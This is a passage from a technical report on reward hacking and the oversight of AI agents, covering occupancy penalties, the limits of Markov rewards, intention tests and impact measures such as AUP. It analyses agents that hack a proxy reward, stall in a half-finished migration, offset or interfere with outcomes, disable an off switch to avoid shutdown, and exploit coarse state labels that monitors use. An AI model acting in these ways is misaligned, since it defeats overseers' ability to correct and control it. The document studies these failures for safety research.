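If the weight on the divergence penalty is too small, the hack scores highest, and if it is too large, the unchanged safe policy does. Suppose the true-reward policy gains 10 points of proxy reward over the safe policy at a divergence of 2, and the hack gains 30 points at a divergence of 5. The weight would have to be above 6.7 for the true-reward policy to beat the hack and below 5 for it to beat the safe policy, so no weight works. If the hack were at a divergence of 10, any weight between 2.5 and 5 would work. When the hack earns more proxy reward than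 the true-reward policy and is also closer to the safe policy, no weight works.

The table gives the percentage of ten seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The test requires policies with some randomness, which Opryshko and colleagues introduced in two ways. Softmax policies choose actions with higher estimated values more often, and epsilon-greedy policies usually take the best action but choose at random 5% of the time. The chi-squared columns use the square root of the divergence, as ORPO does.

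| | Softmax, chi-squared | Softmax, KL | Epsilon-greedy, chi-squared | Epsilon-greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the Rocks and Diamonds environment, the real task is to collect diamonds, but a switch makes rocks appear worth ten times as much. No penalty weight worked for any seed, because the hack yields so much apparent reward that a penalty large enough to deter it also rules out the best policy.

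The test compared only three fixed policies, without any ORPO training. If no weight puts the true-reward policy first, ORPO might still find a policy that improves safely on the reference, which is the only goal of Theorem 5.1. Success in the test doesn't guarantee that ORPO would work either, because a fourth policy could score higher than all three, and each seed could use a different weight. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers made the policies random, as the Absent Supervisor row shows.

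The choice of reference policy probably matters most. Laidlaw and colleagues did very well in their own tomato environment with a reference policy that was already close to the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues used a safe policy that was trained in a version of the environment without the exploit and was farther from the best policy. An occupancy penalty is better suited to refining a good policy than to replacing a poor one.

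Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a reference policy. For each surprising new experience, their program forecasts how training would proceed with and without it, and scores the two resulting policies using the agent's current estimate of return. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Across seven tasks, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. However, it needs initial data that contain no hacking, and those data may explain much of its success. In five of the seven tasks, an agent that simply kept the reward model learned from them did as well as one trained on the true reward.

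Designers who have a trusted policy could also improve it in stages. They would train a modestly better policy, check its work, and use it as the reference policy for the next round. Each round would extend the set of states in which the proxy has some support, so designers might reach a distant goal without one large jump. They would need to re-estimate the correlation between the proxy and good work each round, because a proxy that tracks good work under the old policy may not track it under the new one.

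## What a distribution of states leaves out

An occupancy penalty protects only goals that score each state-action pair separately. It can't distinguish two policies with the same occupancy measure, although people may care a great deal about the difference. For example, one assistant might ask before it deletes a folder, while another asks afterward.

### Asking before and asking after

Suppose the file assistant deletes old folders and needs a manager's permission for each one. The overseer's description of the state records only that an old folder is waiting. At each step, the assistant either asks for permission or deletes a folder.

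| | Asks, then deletes | Deletes, then asks | Flips a coin at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps spent asking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Occupancy of asking, discount 0.99 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.5 |
| Deletions with prior permission | 100% | 0% | about 50% |

Discounting preserves a little information about order, because earlier states count slightly more. But the chi-squared divergence between the first two policies is only about 0.0001, too small for any reasonable penalty to make a difference. The third column shows a risk of training a policy to match the careful assistant's visits. If the new policy can depend only on this description of the state, the coin-flipper is the best match.

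Adding the manager's answer to the state fixes this problem. Deleting a folder without approval then becomes a separate state-action pair, which the careful assistant never visits.

### What rewards over states can express

Even when the state contains everything relevant, some goals can't be written as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no reward on states and actions can express. One of their examples is "always move the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but no reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

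The same thing happens if the file assistant has to write dates consistently. Suppose it handles equal numbers of invoices and contracts and may put either the day or the month first, as long as it does the same in both. Let $I_d$ and $I_m$ be the rewards for the two formats in invoices, and $C_d$ and $C_m$ the rewards in contracts. The consistent policies earn $I_d + C_d$ and $I_m + C_m$, and the inconsistent ones earn $I_d + C_m$ and $I_m + C_d$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the consistent policies can't both earn more than both inconsistent ones.

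Inexpressible tasks also occur outside contrived cases. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states and actions, some sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward, or determines that none exists, by comparing the policies' expected visits to each state. But the algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for a company's file system.

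Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify three classes of goals that rewards mostly can't express. The first class is goals that combine several objectives, which they prove a single reward can express only as a weighted sum of those objectives. Suppose the assistant can give sales 10 points of useful work and legal none, or the reverse, or give each 4. A company that wants its worse-served department to do as well as possible prefers the third option. But with positive weights on both departments, serving only the one with the larger weight always scores higher than the third option.

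The occupancy measure doesn't share this limitation of rewards. Each department's points are a weighted sum of visits, so an overseer who has the occupancy measure can calculate both totals and take the smaller. The overseer can also check date formats from how often the assistant used each one in each kind of document. An aggregate judgment can therefore use information that training on a single reward can't.

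Skalse and Abate's "modal goals" are harder because they concern what an agent could have done. One example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Suppose two companies' assistants each move 50 files into an archive, and only the first company's archive allows files to be restored. The states the two assistants visit look identical, but the second assistant can't undo its move. For any one known environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and write a reward to match. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does this for every environment, unless the goal never depended on what was possible. Impact measures try to capture such losses directly by comparison with a baseline.

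The remaining class is goals that involve an aversion to risk, and these depend on how outcomes vary between runs.

### Half of every day, or all of half the days

Suppose one assistant locks the customer register every afternoon while it tidies the entries. Another locks it all day on half of all days, chosen at random. The figures below ignore discounting.

| | Every afternoon | Half of all days |
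|---|---|---|
| Average share of time locked | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation between days | 0 | 50 points |
| Average of the squared share | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Days with the register locked over three-quarters of the time | none | half |

If customers can wait until morning but leave after a full day, the second assistant is much worse. No reward defined on the states in this description can distinguish the two assistants, because their averages are equal.

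Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the general problem. Let $d_n$ be the share of time spent in each state, averaged over $n$ runs, and let $F$ be the function by which people judge those shares. Researchers usually optimize the first of these quantities, although a user who sees only $n$ runs experiences the second:

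$$\zeta_\infty(\pi) = F\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[d_n]\big), \qquad \zeta_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[F(d_n)\big].$$

For an ordinary reward, $F$ is a weighted sum, so the two formulas give the same value. For a convex $F$, such as the squared share, the first can give a smaller value. The second assistant scores 0.25 under the first formula. Under the second, it scores 0.50 for a single day and 0.275 for ten days taken together, because the good and bad days partly offset each other.

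The problem affects occupancy penalties directly, because a divergence is a convex function of the visits. If the first assistant is the reference policy, the second has a KL divergence of zero from it. An overseer who computed the divergence for each day and then averaged would get 0.69, because no day of the second assistant's work looks like a day of the first's. Theorem 5.1 still holds, because every reward it covers is equal for the two assistants, but it doesn't cover the harm of a full day's closure unless the state records how long the register has been locked.

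Mutti and colleagues prove that the loss from optimizing the wrong quantity shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of runs. But their bound is very loose. With two states, ten steps per run and 95% confidence, it gives no information until there are more than 10,000 runs. The number of runs people will actually experience is a better guide. In their example of a trading strategy, an investor gets only one run, so the average over imaginary repetitions matters little to that investor.

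Longer runs don't always help either. If an assistant ruins the register in its first minute on half its runs, no single run will resemble the average over all runs, however long it lasts. Mutti and colleagues had suggested that this gap fades in endless runs, but *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that the number of runs still matters in that case. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) plans for a single run rather than for the average.

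Designers can't always capture risk aversion by adjusting the reward. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would still choose the first. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the total reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no other reward on states and actions reproduces the effect across all possible trajectories, because a cautious agent's next choice may depend on how much it has already earned, which the state needn't record.

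An overseer can still measure the spread after the fact. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes simulating many runs of each policy and rejecting any policy whose rate of rule violations or average loss in the worst runs exceeds a limit. The overseer would then compare averages among the remaining policies. This would easily separate the two assistants, provided the simulations include the bad days.

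### When the state is the whole conversation

Both problems disappear if the state contains the entire past. Asking before acting then leads to a different state from asking afterward, and an assistant can take into account how long it has locked the register. Mutti and colleagues use the same idea to turn any single-run problem of limited length into an ordinary one with a larger set of states. An LLM agent's state already takes this form, because the model chooses each action based on its whole context.

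But almost no such state occurs twice. Suppose an assistant has ten equally likely actions at each step, and an overseer collects 10,000 runs from each of two identical copies. After $k$ steps, the expected number of pairs of runs, one from each copy, with the same history is $10^8/10^k$. That is 10,000 pairs after four steps, one after eight, and 0.0001 after twelve. In these samples, two copies of the same policy appear to spend most of their time in different states. No sample could confirm the coverage condition of Theorem 5.1 either. A real LLM agent chooses among far more than ten texts at each step.

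An overseer with access to both models can use their action probabilities to calculate the KL divergence, without needing histories to recur. But this goes back to comparing actions, and it counts harmless differences in full.

So any useful comparison of states needs a coarser description, which gives many histories the same label. Merging states can lower a divergence but never raise it, so a coarse description may hide a difference but can't create one. Suppose that under the reference policy the assistant has just deleted a folder with permission in 9.9% of steps and without permission in 0.1%. Under a new policy the figures are 1% and 9%. With separate labels, these two states contribute 8.0 to the chi-squared divergence. If both are labeled "folder just deleted", they contribute nothing, because their combined share is 10% under either policy.

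Whoever builds the comparison chooses how to describe the situations. They may write a list of labels, choose the inputs to a classifier, or have another model summarize each situation. Their descriptions may not match what the company cares about. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), raise a similar difficulty for programs that learn rewards from people. The person may be tracking a different state from the one in the program, so the program has to learn which states are relevant as well as how good they are.

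A bad description of states does more harm when an agent is trained on it. If a penalty depends on the labels, the agent isn't penalized for any change that leaves them the same, and reinforcement learning will favor such changes if they raise the proxy reward. An overseer who checks the trained policy with the same labels won't see the problem, but might catch it with a second set of labels kept out of training.

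### States that are good only as a means

An overseer with a good description still has to decide how good each state is. People often judge a situation by what it is likely to lead to. They may rate a half-finished move to a new filing system highly because the new system will be excellent, even though people can't find files in the meantime. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show what can happen when an agent optimizes such ratings.

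The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or continue to the goal. The goal has a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state. For the file assistant, the common state could be routine work, the intermediate state a half-finished migration, and the goal the day the new system starts working.

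Take $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, the values Marklund and colleagues use in their illustration. An agent that always moves on spends 15/17 of its time in the common state and 1/17 in each of the others, for an average reward of $19/17 \approx 1.12$. The *value* $V$ of a state is the total future reward to expect from it under the best policy, measured against this average. Now suppose the judge's score mixes the two,

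$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V,$$

with $\beta = 0.15$. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change which policy is best, so the table sets the value of the common state to 0.

| | Common state | Intermediate state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward $r$ | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value $V$ | 0 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| Judge's score $\hat r$ | 0 | 1.7 | 19.8 |

The judge still rates the goal far above the other states. But an agent that always moves on now averages 1.26 points per step, while one that stops in the intermediate state averages 1.7. Optimization therefore produces an assistant that leaves the migration half-finished forever, with a true average of −1, the lowest possible. With these numbers, any $\beta$ above about 0.13 is enough to cause this, and with $M = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, 0.002 is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the mixture, the worst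 policy scores highest once the goal is valuable and rare enough.

Learning the score from human choices can produce the full mixture. Suppose people compare two single moves from the same state and tend to prefer the one that leads somewhere more promising. The usual method assumes they are comparing immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this case, with enough data connecting all the states, the method learns the value function, up to a constant.

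An agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge did something similar. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent, trained on a reward learned from people, stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that maximizes a reward learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapists' sessions. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a good early step. An AI therapist rewarded for that step might ask for one-minute efforts forever, because a cured patient leaves and the reward stops.

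Their theorem about slight mixtures covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of mixing to be too strict for real settings. Still, the two conditions behind the failure seem common, and many office projects meet both: the goal is hard to revisit, and the agent can wait in an unpleasant but promising state.

MONA's approval is also a judgment of promise, but it avoids the same failure because MONA never adds approvals up over a run. In the intermediate state, continuing to the goal has better prospects than waiting, so the agent continues. The harm comes from summing promise over time, as when an overseer inspects a project every day and averages the marks. One remedy is to score the change in promise since the last inspection, which is zero for a project that stands still. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that rewards of this form, with suitable discounting,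 leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Van Roy describes another remedy, in which the learning program models a person's choice as depending on the rewards so far plus the value of the final state, and estimates the two separately.

### Aiming for a state and drifting into it

Suppose two assistants each fill a backup server with spare copies, and the audit log stops because the server has no room left. One assistant made the copies as a precaution and lost track of the space, while the other wanted the log to stop. They may have visited the same states, but an overseer should expect them to behave very differently once someone buys a larger server.

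*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome of its action if another action would be at least as good for the agent, were that action also certain to bring about the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose burning the garage is worth 9 to Bob, 10 for the money minus 1 for the fire, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the money were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he intends to get the money. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

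For a policy $\pi$, an alternative $\hat\pi$ and a set of outcomes $Y$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y=Y_\pi}\big],$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility and the subscript means that the outcomes in $Y$ are fixed as they would be under $\pi$. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition, which keeps out side effects like the car. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome. Intermediate steps count as intended if the agent needs them for its goal.

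Nobody can read an LLM's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behavior. The overseer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes course. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every such change and switches policy only when it gains by switching. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still headed right, so getting the coin was not its reason for going right. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

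The overseer of the two file assistants could run the same kind of test in a copy of the system where the audit log is already off. The careful assistant should keep making spare copies, and the other should stop. Ordinary records of visited states don't contain this evidence because they were collected while the log was on.

The test can mislead when the agent learns something from the change. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Intention in this sense is also a poor measure of harm, since Alice's loss is the same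 whether Bob intended the car to burn or only knew that it would.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly behavior points toward a goal, without changing the environment's outcomes. They ask how much better one can predict the agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_b\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_b(a_t\mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big].$$

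Here $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The policy $\pi_b$ pursues $U$ with competence $b$ and is otherwise as random as possible, which is why the measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that can go left or right and always goes toward the cheese scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while one that goes toward it 80% of the time scores 0.19. The score is zero for any goal the agent can't influence. An agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that seeks it.

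In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to as many as four and measured how goal-directed the best policy was each time. The score fell as the goal became easier, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying to reach it. This matters for judging drift, because if most ways of managing files eventually fill the server, a full server gives an overseer little evidence of what the assistant was trying to do.

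The measure and the occupancy lead to different conclusions about the slipping agent from the start of the report. We can treat each save as a choice between a safe method and one that overwrites the register, with a utility of 1 if the register survives the save. The new policy chooses the safe method 98% of the time and scores 0.60 out of a possible 0.69. This score suggests that the policy is trying quite hard to keep the register, although it destroys the register in 87% of its 100-step runs.

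That verdict depends on how the overseer lists the choices. If there are 100 ways to save and only one is harmful, an assistant choosing at random would slip 1% of the time, half as often as the new policy. If the new policy spreads its other saves evenly over the safe methods, its score is about 0.004, which is slight evidence that it steers toward destroying the register.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures can't be objective because they show only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each answer requires a different model. With two mice that react to each other, the calculation can become intractable. One of their weaker objections is that in a grid without cheese, every mouse is equally goal-directed toward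 cheese, but they all score zero, which seems right. MacDermott and colleagues already concede that their results depend heavily on the choice of variables, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads to different states.

The intervention test is less sensitive to how the overseer lists the choices. If the assistant keeps saving the same way when the register is already gone, it probably wasn't saving that way to destroy the register, whether it had two ways to save or a hundred. But someone has to suspect the right outcome before testing for it, and the assistant has to respond to the missing register rather than to a suspicion that it is being tested.

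## Measuring how much an agent changes the world

An occupancy penalty can't distinguish the two assistants that each moved 50 files into an archive, although only one of them can get the files back. An *impact measure* is meant to capture such differences by penalizing an agent for how much it changes the world, or what can still be achieved in it, compared with a baseline. Designers have to specify the task, but they hope to avoid listing everything the agent should leave alone. For comparison, they need a way to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but they don't need a trusted policy.

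In the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made standard, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is a weight. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase at the cost of a few seconds, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. Designers choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and a poor baseline can lead an agent to do damage that it would not have done without any penalty.

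### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, a small grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a certain square, which takes equally long whether or not it touches the dish. Without a penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone. When it was penalized for deviating from the starting state, it took the dish off the belt under either of the two main deviation measures, because nobody can restore that state once the customer has eaten. Blocking changes that the agent didn't cause is called *interference*. A file assistant with the same baseline would have a reason to stop colleagues from deleting their own drafts.

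The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that baseline the customer eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Once the vase would have broken in the baseline, the agent incurs a penalty at every step while the real vase is intact. After collecting the points, the agent put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

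Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent offsetting. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, in the same step that earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. The table gives the results for relative reachability with discounting, a deviation measure explained below.

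| | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sushi alone | no | yes | yes |
| Keeps the rescued vase safe | yes | no | yes |

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even without the agent's latest action, so the baseline includes the breakage. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which a simulator predicts what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing further. The penalty compares the two predicted futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues average over all later moments, giving distant ones less weight.

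Rollouts create a problem of their own. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with an agent that leaves a house to go to a store. If the agent leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized then. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door, even though people want it to offset its own action in this case.

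Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to inaction from the start in this later paper. To keep the agent from undoing its task, they suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete, such as every state with the vase off the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, see three problems with this. A reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing its task may also make it ignore side effects, many tasks have no clear end, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They propose using a causal model of the task instead. The agent would be free to undo effects that were only means to the goal, like the open door, but not the consequences of the goal itself, like the intact vase. They leave open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal.

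Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so spilling coffee on the seats wouldn't count as a side effect when compared with inaction. An inaction rollout also assumes the agent does nothing after its next action, so an agent considering a jump can't count on being able to land. Designers can substitute a sensible default, such as following the road, but they need a new one for each kind of task.

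### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Early deviation measures penalized an agent according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. If return is impossible, the penalty is at its maximum, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a box blocks the way to the goal, and any push is irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. An agent penalized for irreversibility pushed the box into a corner, where it would stay forever, because a push that left the box movable would have received the same penalty.

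*Relative reachability* instead counts how many states become harder to reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$,

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[g^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get there and $g$ is a discount factor. The deviation is the average loss over all states in the set $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

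*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set $\mathcal{A}$ of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other things someone might want done. If $V_r(s)$ is the most discounted reward that the agent could collect from state $s$ under auxiliary reward $r$, then

$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{A}}\big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

A corridor has six squares, with a vase on the fifth. A robot can stand on squares 1 to 4 while the vase is intact, and on any of the six after walking into the vase and breaking it, which makes ten states. The robot starts on square 4 with the vase intact. If it waits, it can still reach all ten states. If it steps forward and breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the four states with an intact vase. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is $4/10 = 0.4$. With a discount factor of $g = 0.9$, the lost states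 count for less the farther away they were, and the penalty is $(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/10 \approx 0.344$.

For attainable utility, suppose first that each state has its own auxiliary reward, which gives one point when the robot reaches that state. The losses are the same as before, but breaking the vase also brings the six broken-vase states one step closer. Attainable utility counts these gains as change too, which raises the penalty to 0.394. The table also includes two smaller sets of auxiliary rewards and, for comparison, a harmless step back from the vase.

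| | Break the vase | Step back |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, no discounting | 0.400 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, discount 0.9 | 0.344 | 0.055 |
| Attainable utility, one goal for each state | 0.394 | 0.082 |
| Attainable utility, one goal: square 1 with the vase intact | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| Attainable utility, one goal: square 6 | 0.090 | 0.081 |

If reaching square 6 is the only auxiliary goal, the agent is penalized hardly more for breaking the vase than for stepping away from it. Attainable utility protects the vase only if some auxiliary goal is easier to achieve with the vase intact. The hope is that this will often be the case without anyone planning it, because damage tends to make many goals harder to achieve.

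Turner and colleagues call training with this penalty *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). Their agent is trained on

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward available under auxiliary reward $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The denominator keeps the size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering.

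Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gaining abilities as well as losing them because it might disable its off switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch increases the agent's ability to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Rollouts also affect the size of the penalty. Suppose an agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives one point for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points, and waiting one step is worth 249 because the agent can still disable the switch next. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1 when the alternative is waiting one step, but 250 when the alternative is a rollout in which the agent keeps waiting until it shuts down.

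### Future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a similar measure from a simple idea. Side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place, and nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. So they add a reward for being able to complete a future task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. On its own, this reward encourages interference, because the agent would take the sushi from the customer to keep future sushi tasks possible. They therefore imagine a second agent that starts the future task from the baseline state, and pay only when both agents have reached the goal:

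$$\text{auxiliary reward} = \beta D\sum_i p_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}\big].$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $n_i$ and $n'_i$ are the numbers of steps that the real agent and the imagined one need to complete it. The factor $D$ represents the chance that the future task begins now, which is 1 when the current task ends and $1-g$ before that. The slower of the two agents determines the reward, so the real agent gains nothing by preserving its ability to do a task that inaction would have made impossible.

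In the corridor, with $\beta$ and $D$ left out, this sum is 0.793 if the robot waits and 0.450 if it breaks the vase. Before rounding, the two values differ by 0.344, the same as the relative reachability penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when nothing happens by chance, the two methods create the same incentives and doing nothing maximizes the auxiliary reward, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let it happen in that one case and protect the vase in the other nine. This requires a baseline with the same chance events as the actual run, which is available only in a simulator.

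### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested these measures on small puzzles, each designed to reveal one fault. Turner and colleagues used five puzzles, and the full version of AUP behaved correctly in all of them. Altered versions failed in different ways. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked a passing pallet. When the baseline was inaction from the start, it put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. When the penalty counted only losses, it disabled its off switch. Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary rewards at random, and five were enough for the agent to behave correctly in the crate puzzle.

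The future-tasks experiments also tested using a neural network's estimates when exact calculation takes too much computation. The last column of the table shows the results with these estimates. The agent labeled as having a reversibility reward earned extra reward for being able to return to the start.

| Side effects per run | No extra reward | Reversibility | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, network |
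|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box in the way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes, two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes, three coins | 3 | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 |

The three-box puzzle is still tiny, and the exact method couldn't handle it. The network avoided about two-thirds of the side effects there.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent walks through the grid, creating or destroying cells, and can disturb fragile patterns just by coming close. The worlds have billions of possible states. The paper concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

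Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made AUP work there with a single auxiliary reward that wasn't designed to relate to the task. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number. The agent then practiced maximizing that number for a million steps to produce an estimate of $Q$. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the real task with a penalty for changing how high the number could go. The researchers measured side effects by how far green cell patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent, but never told the agent that green cells mattered. They compared the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

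| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build, with more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

An agent given a cruder penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting value, did better on side effects in two of the three tasks where little changed without the agent acting, but it earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, it wandered around and usually earned nothing.

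The results are impressive for such an uninformative goal, but they are not fully explained. In the earlier puzzles, agents with more auxiliary rewards caused fewer side effects. In SafeLife, one auxiliary reward worked well while four or eight worked poorly, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. They suspect that the penalty also happened to speed up learning of the main task. If so, part of the benefit may not carry over to other environments.

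### Impact measures for LLM agents

Little of the work published in 2025 and 2026 applies these measures to LLM agents. The closest is a method by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, that keeps the form of the AUP penalty and changes what goes into it. An agent gives each available action a score $U(s,a)$. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models, each give it a score $q_i(s,a)$. One action, $a_0$, is a conservative default, such as deferring to a person. The program then picks the action with the highest value of

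$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

Overman and Bayati also replace the fixed weight with one that adjusts itself. If $\ell_t$ is the harm observed after step $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the average harm that the designers will accept, then

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. The weight rises after harm and falls slowly while all goes well. Suppose the default action never does harm, every other action has a nonzero penalty, and the default always wins once the weight reaches $\bar\lambda$. If the weight starts at $\lambda_0$, no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the average harm over $n$ steps is then at most

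$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\bar\lambda = 1$, the limit is 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.051 after 10,000.

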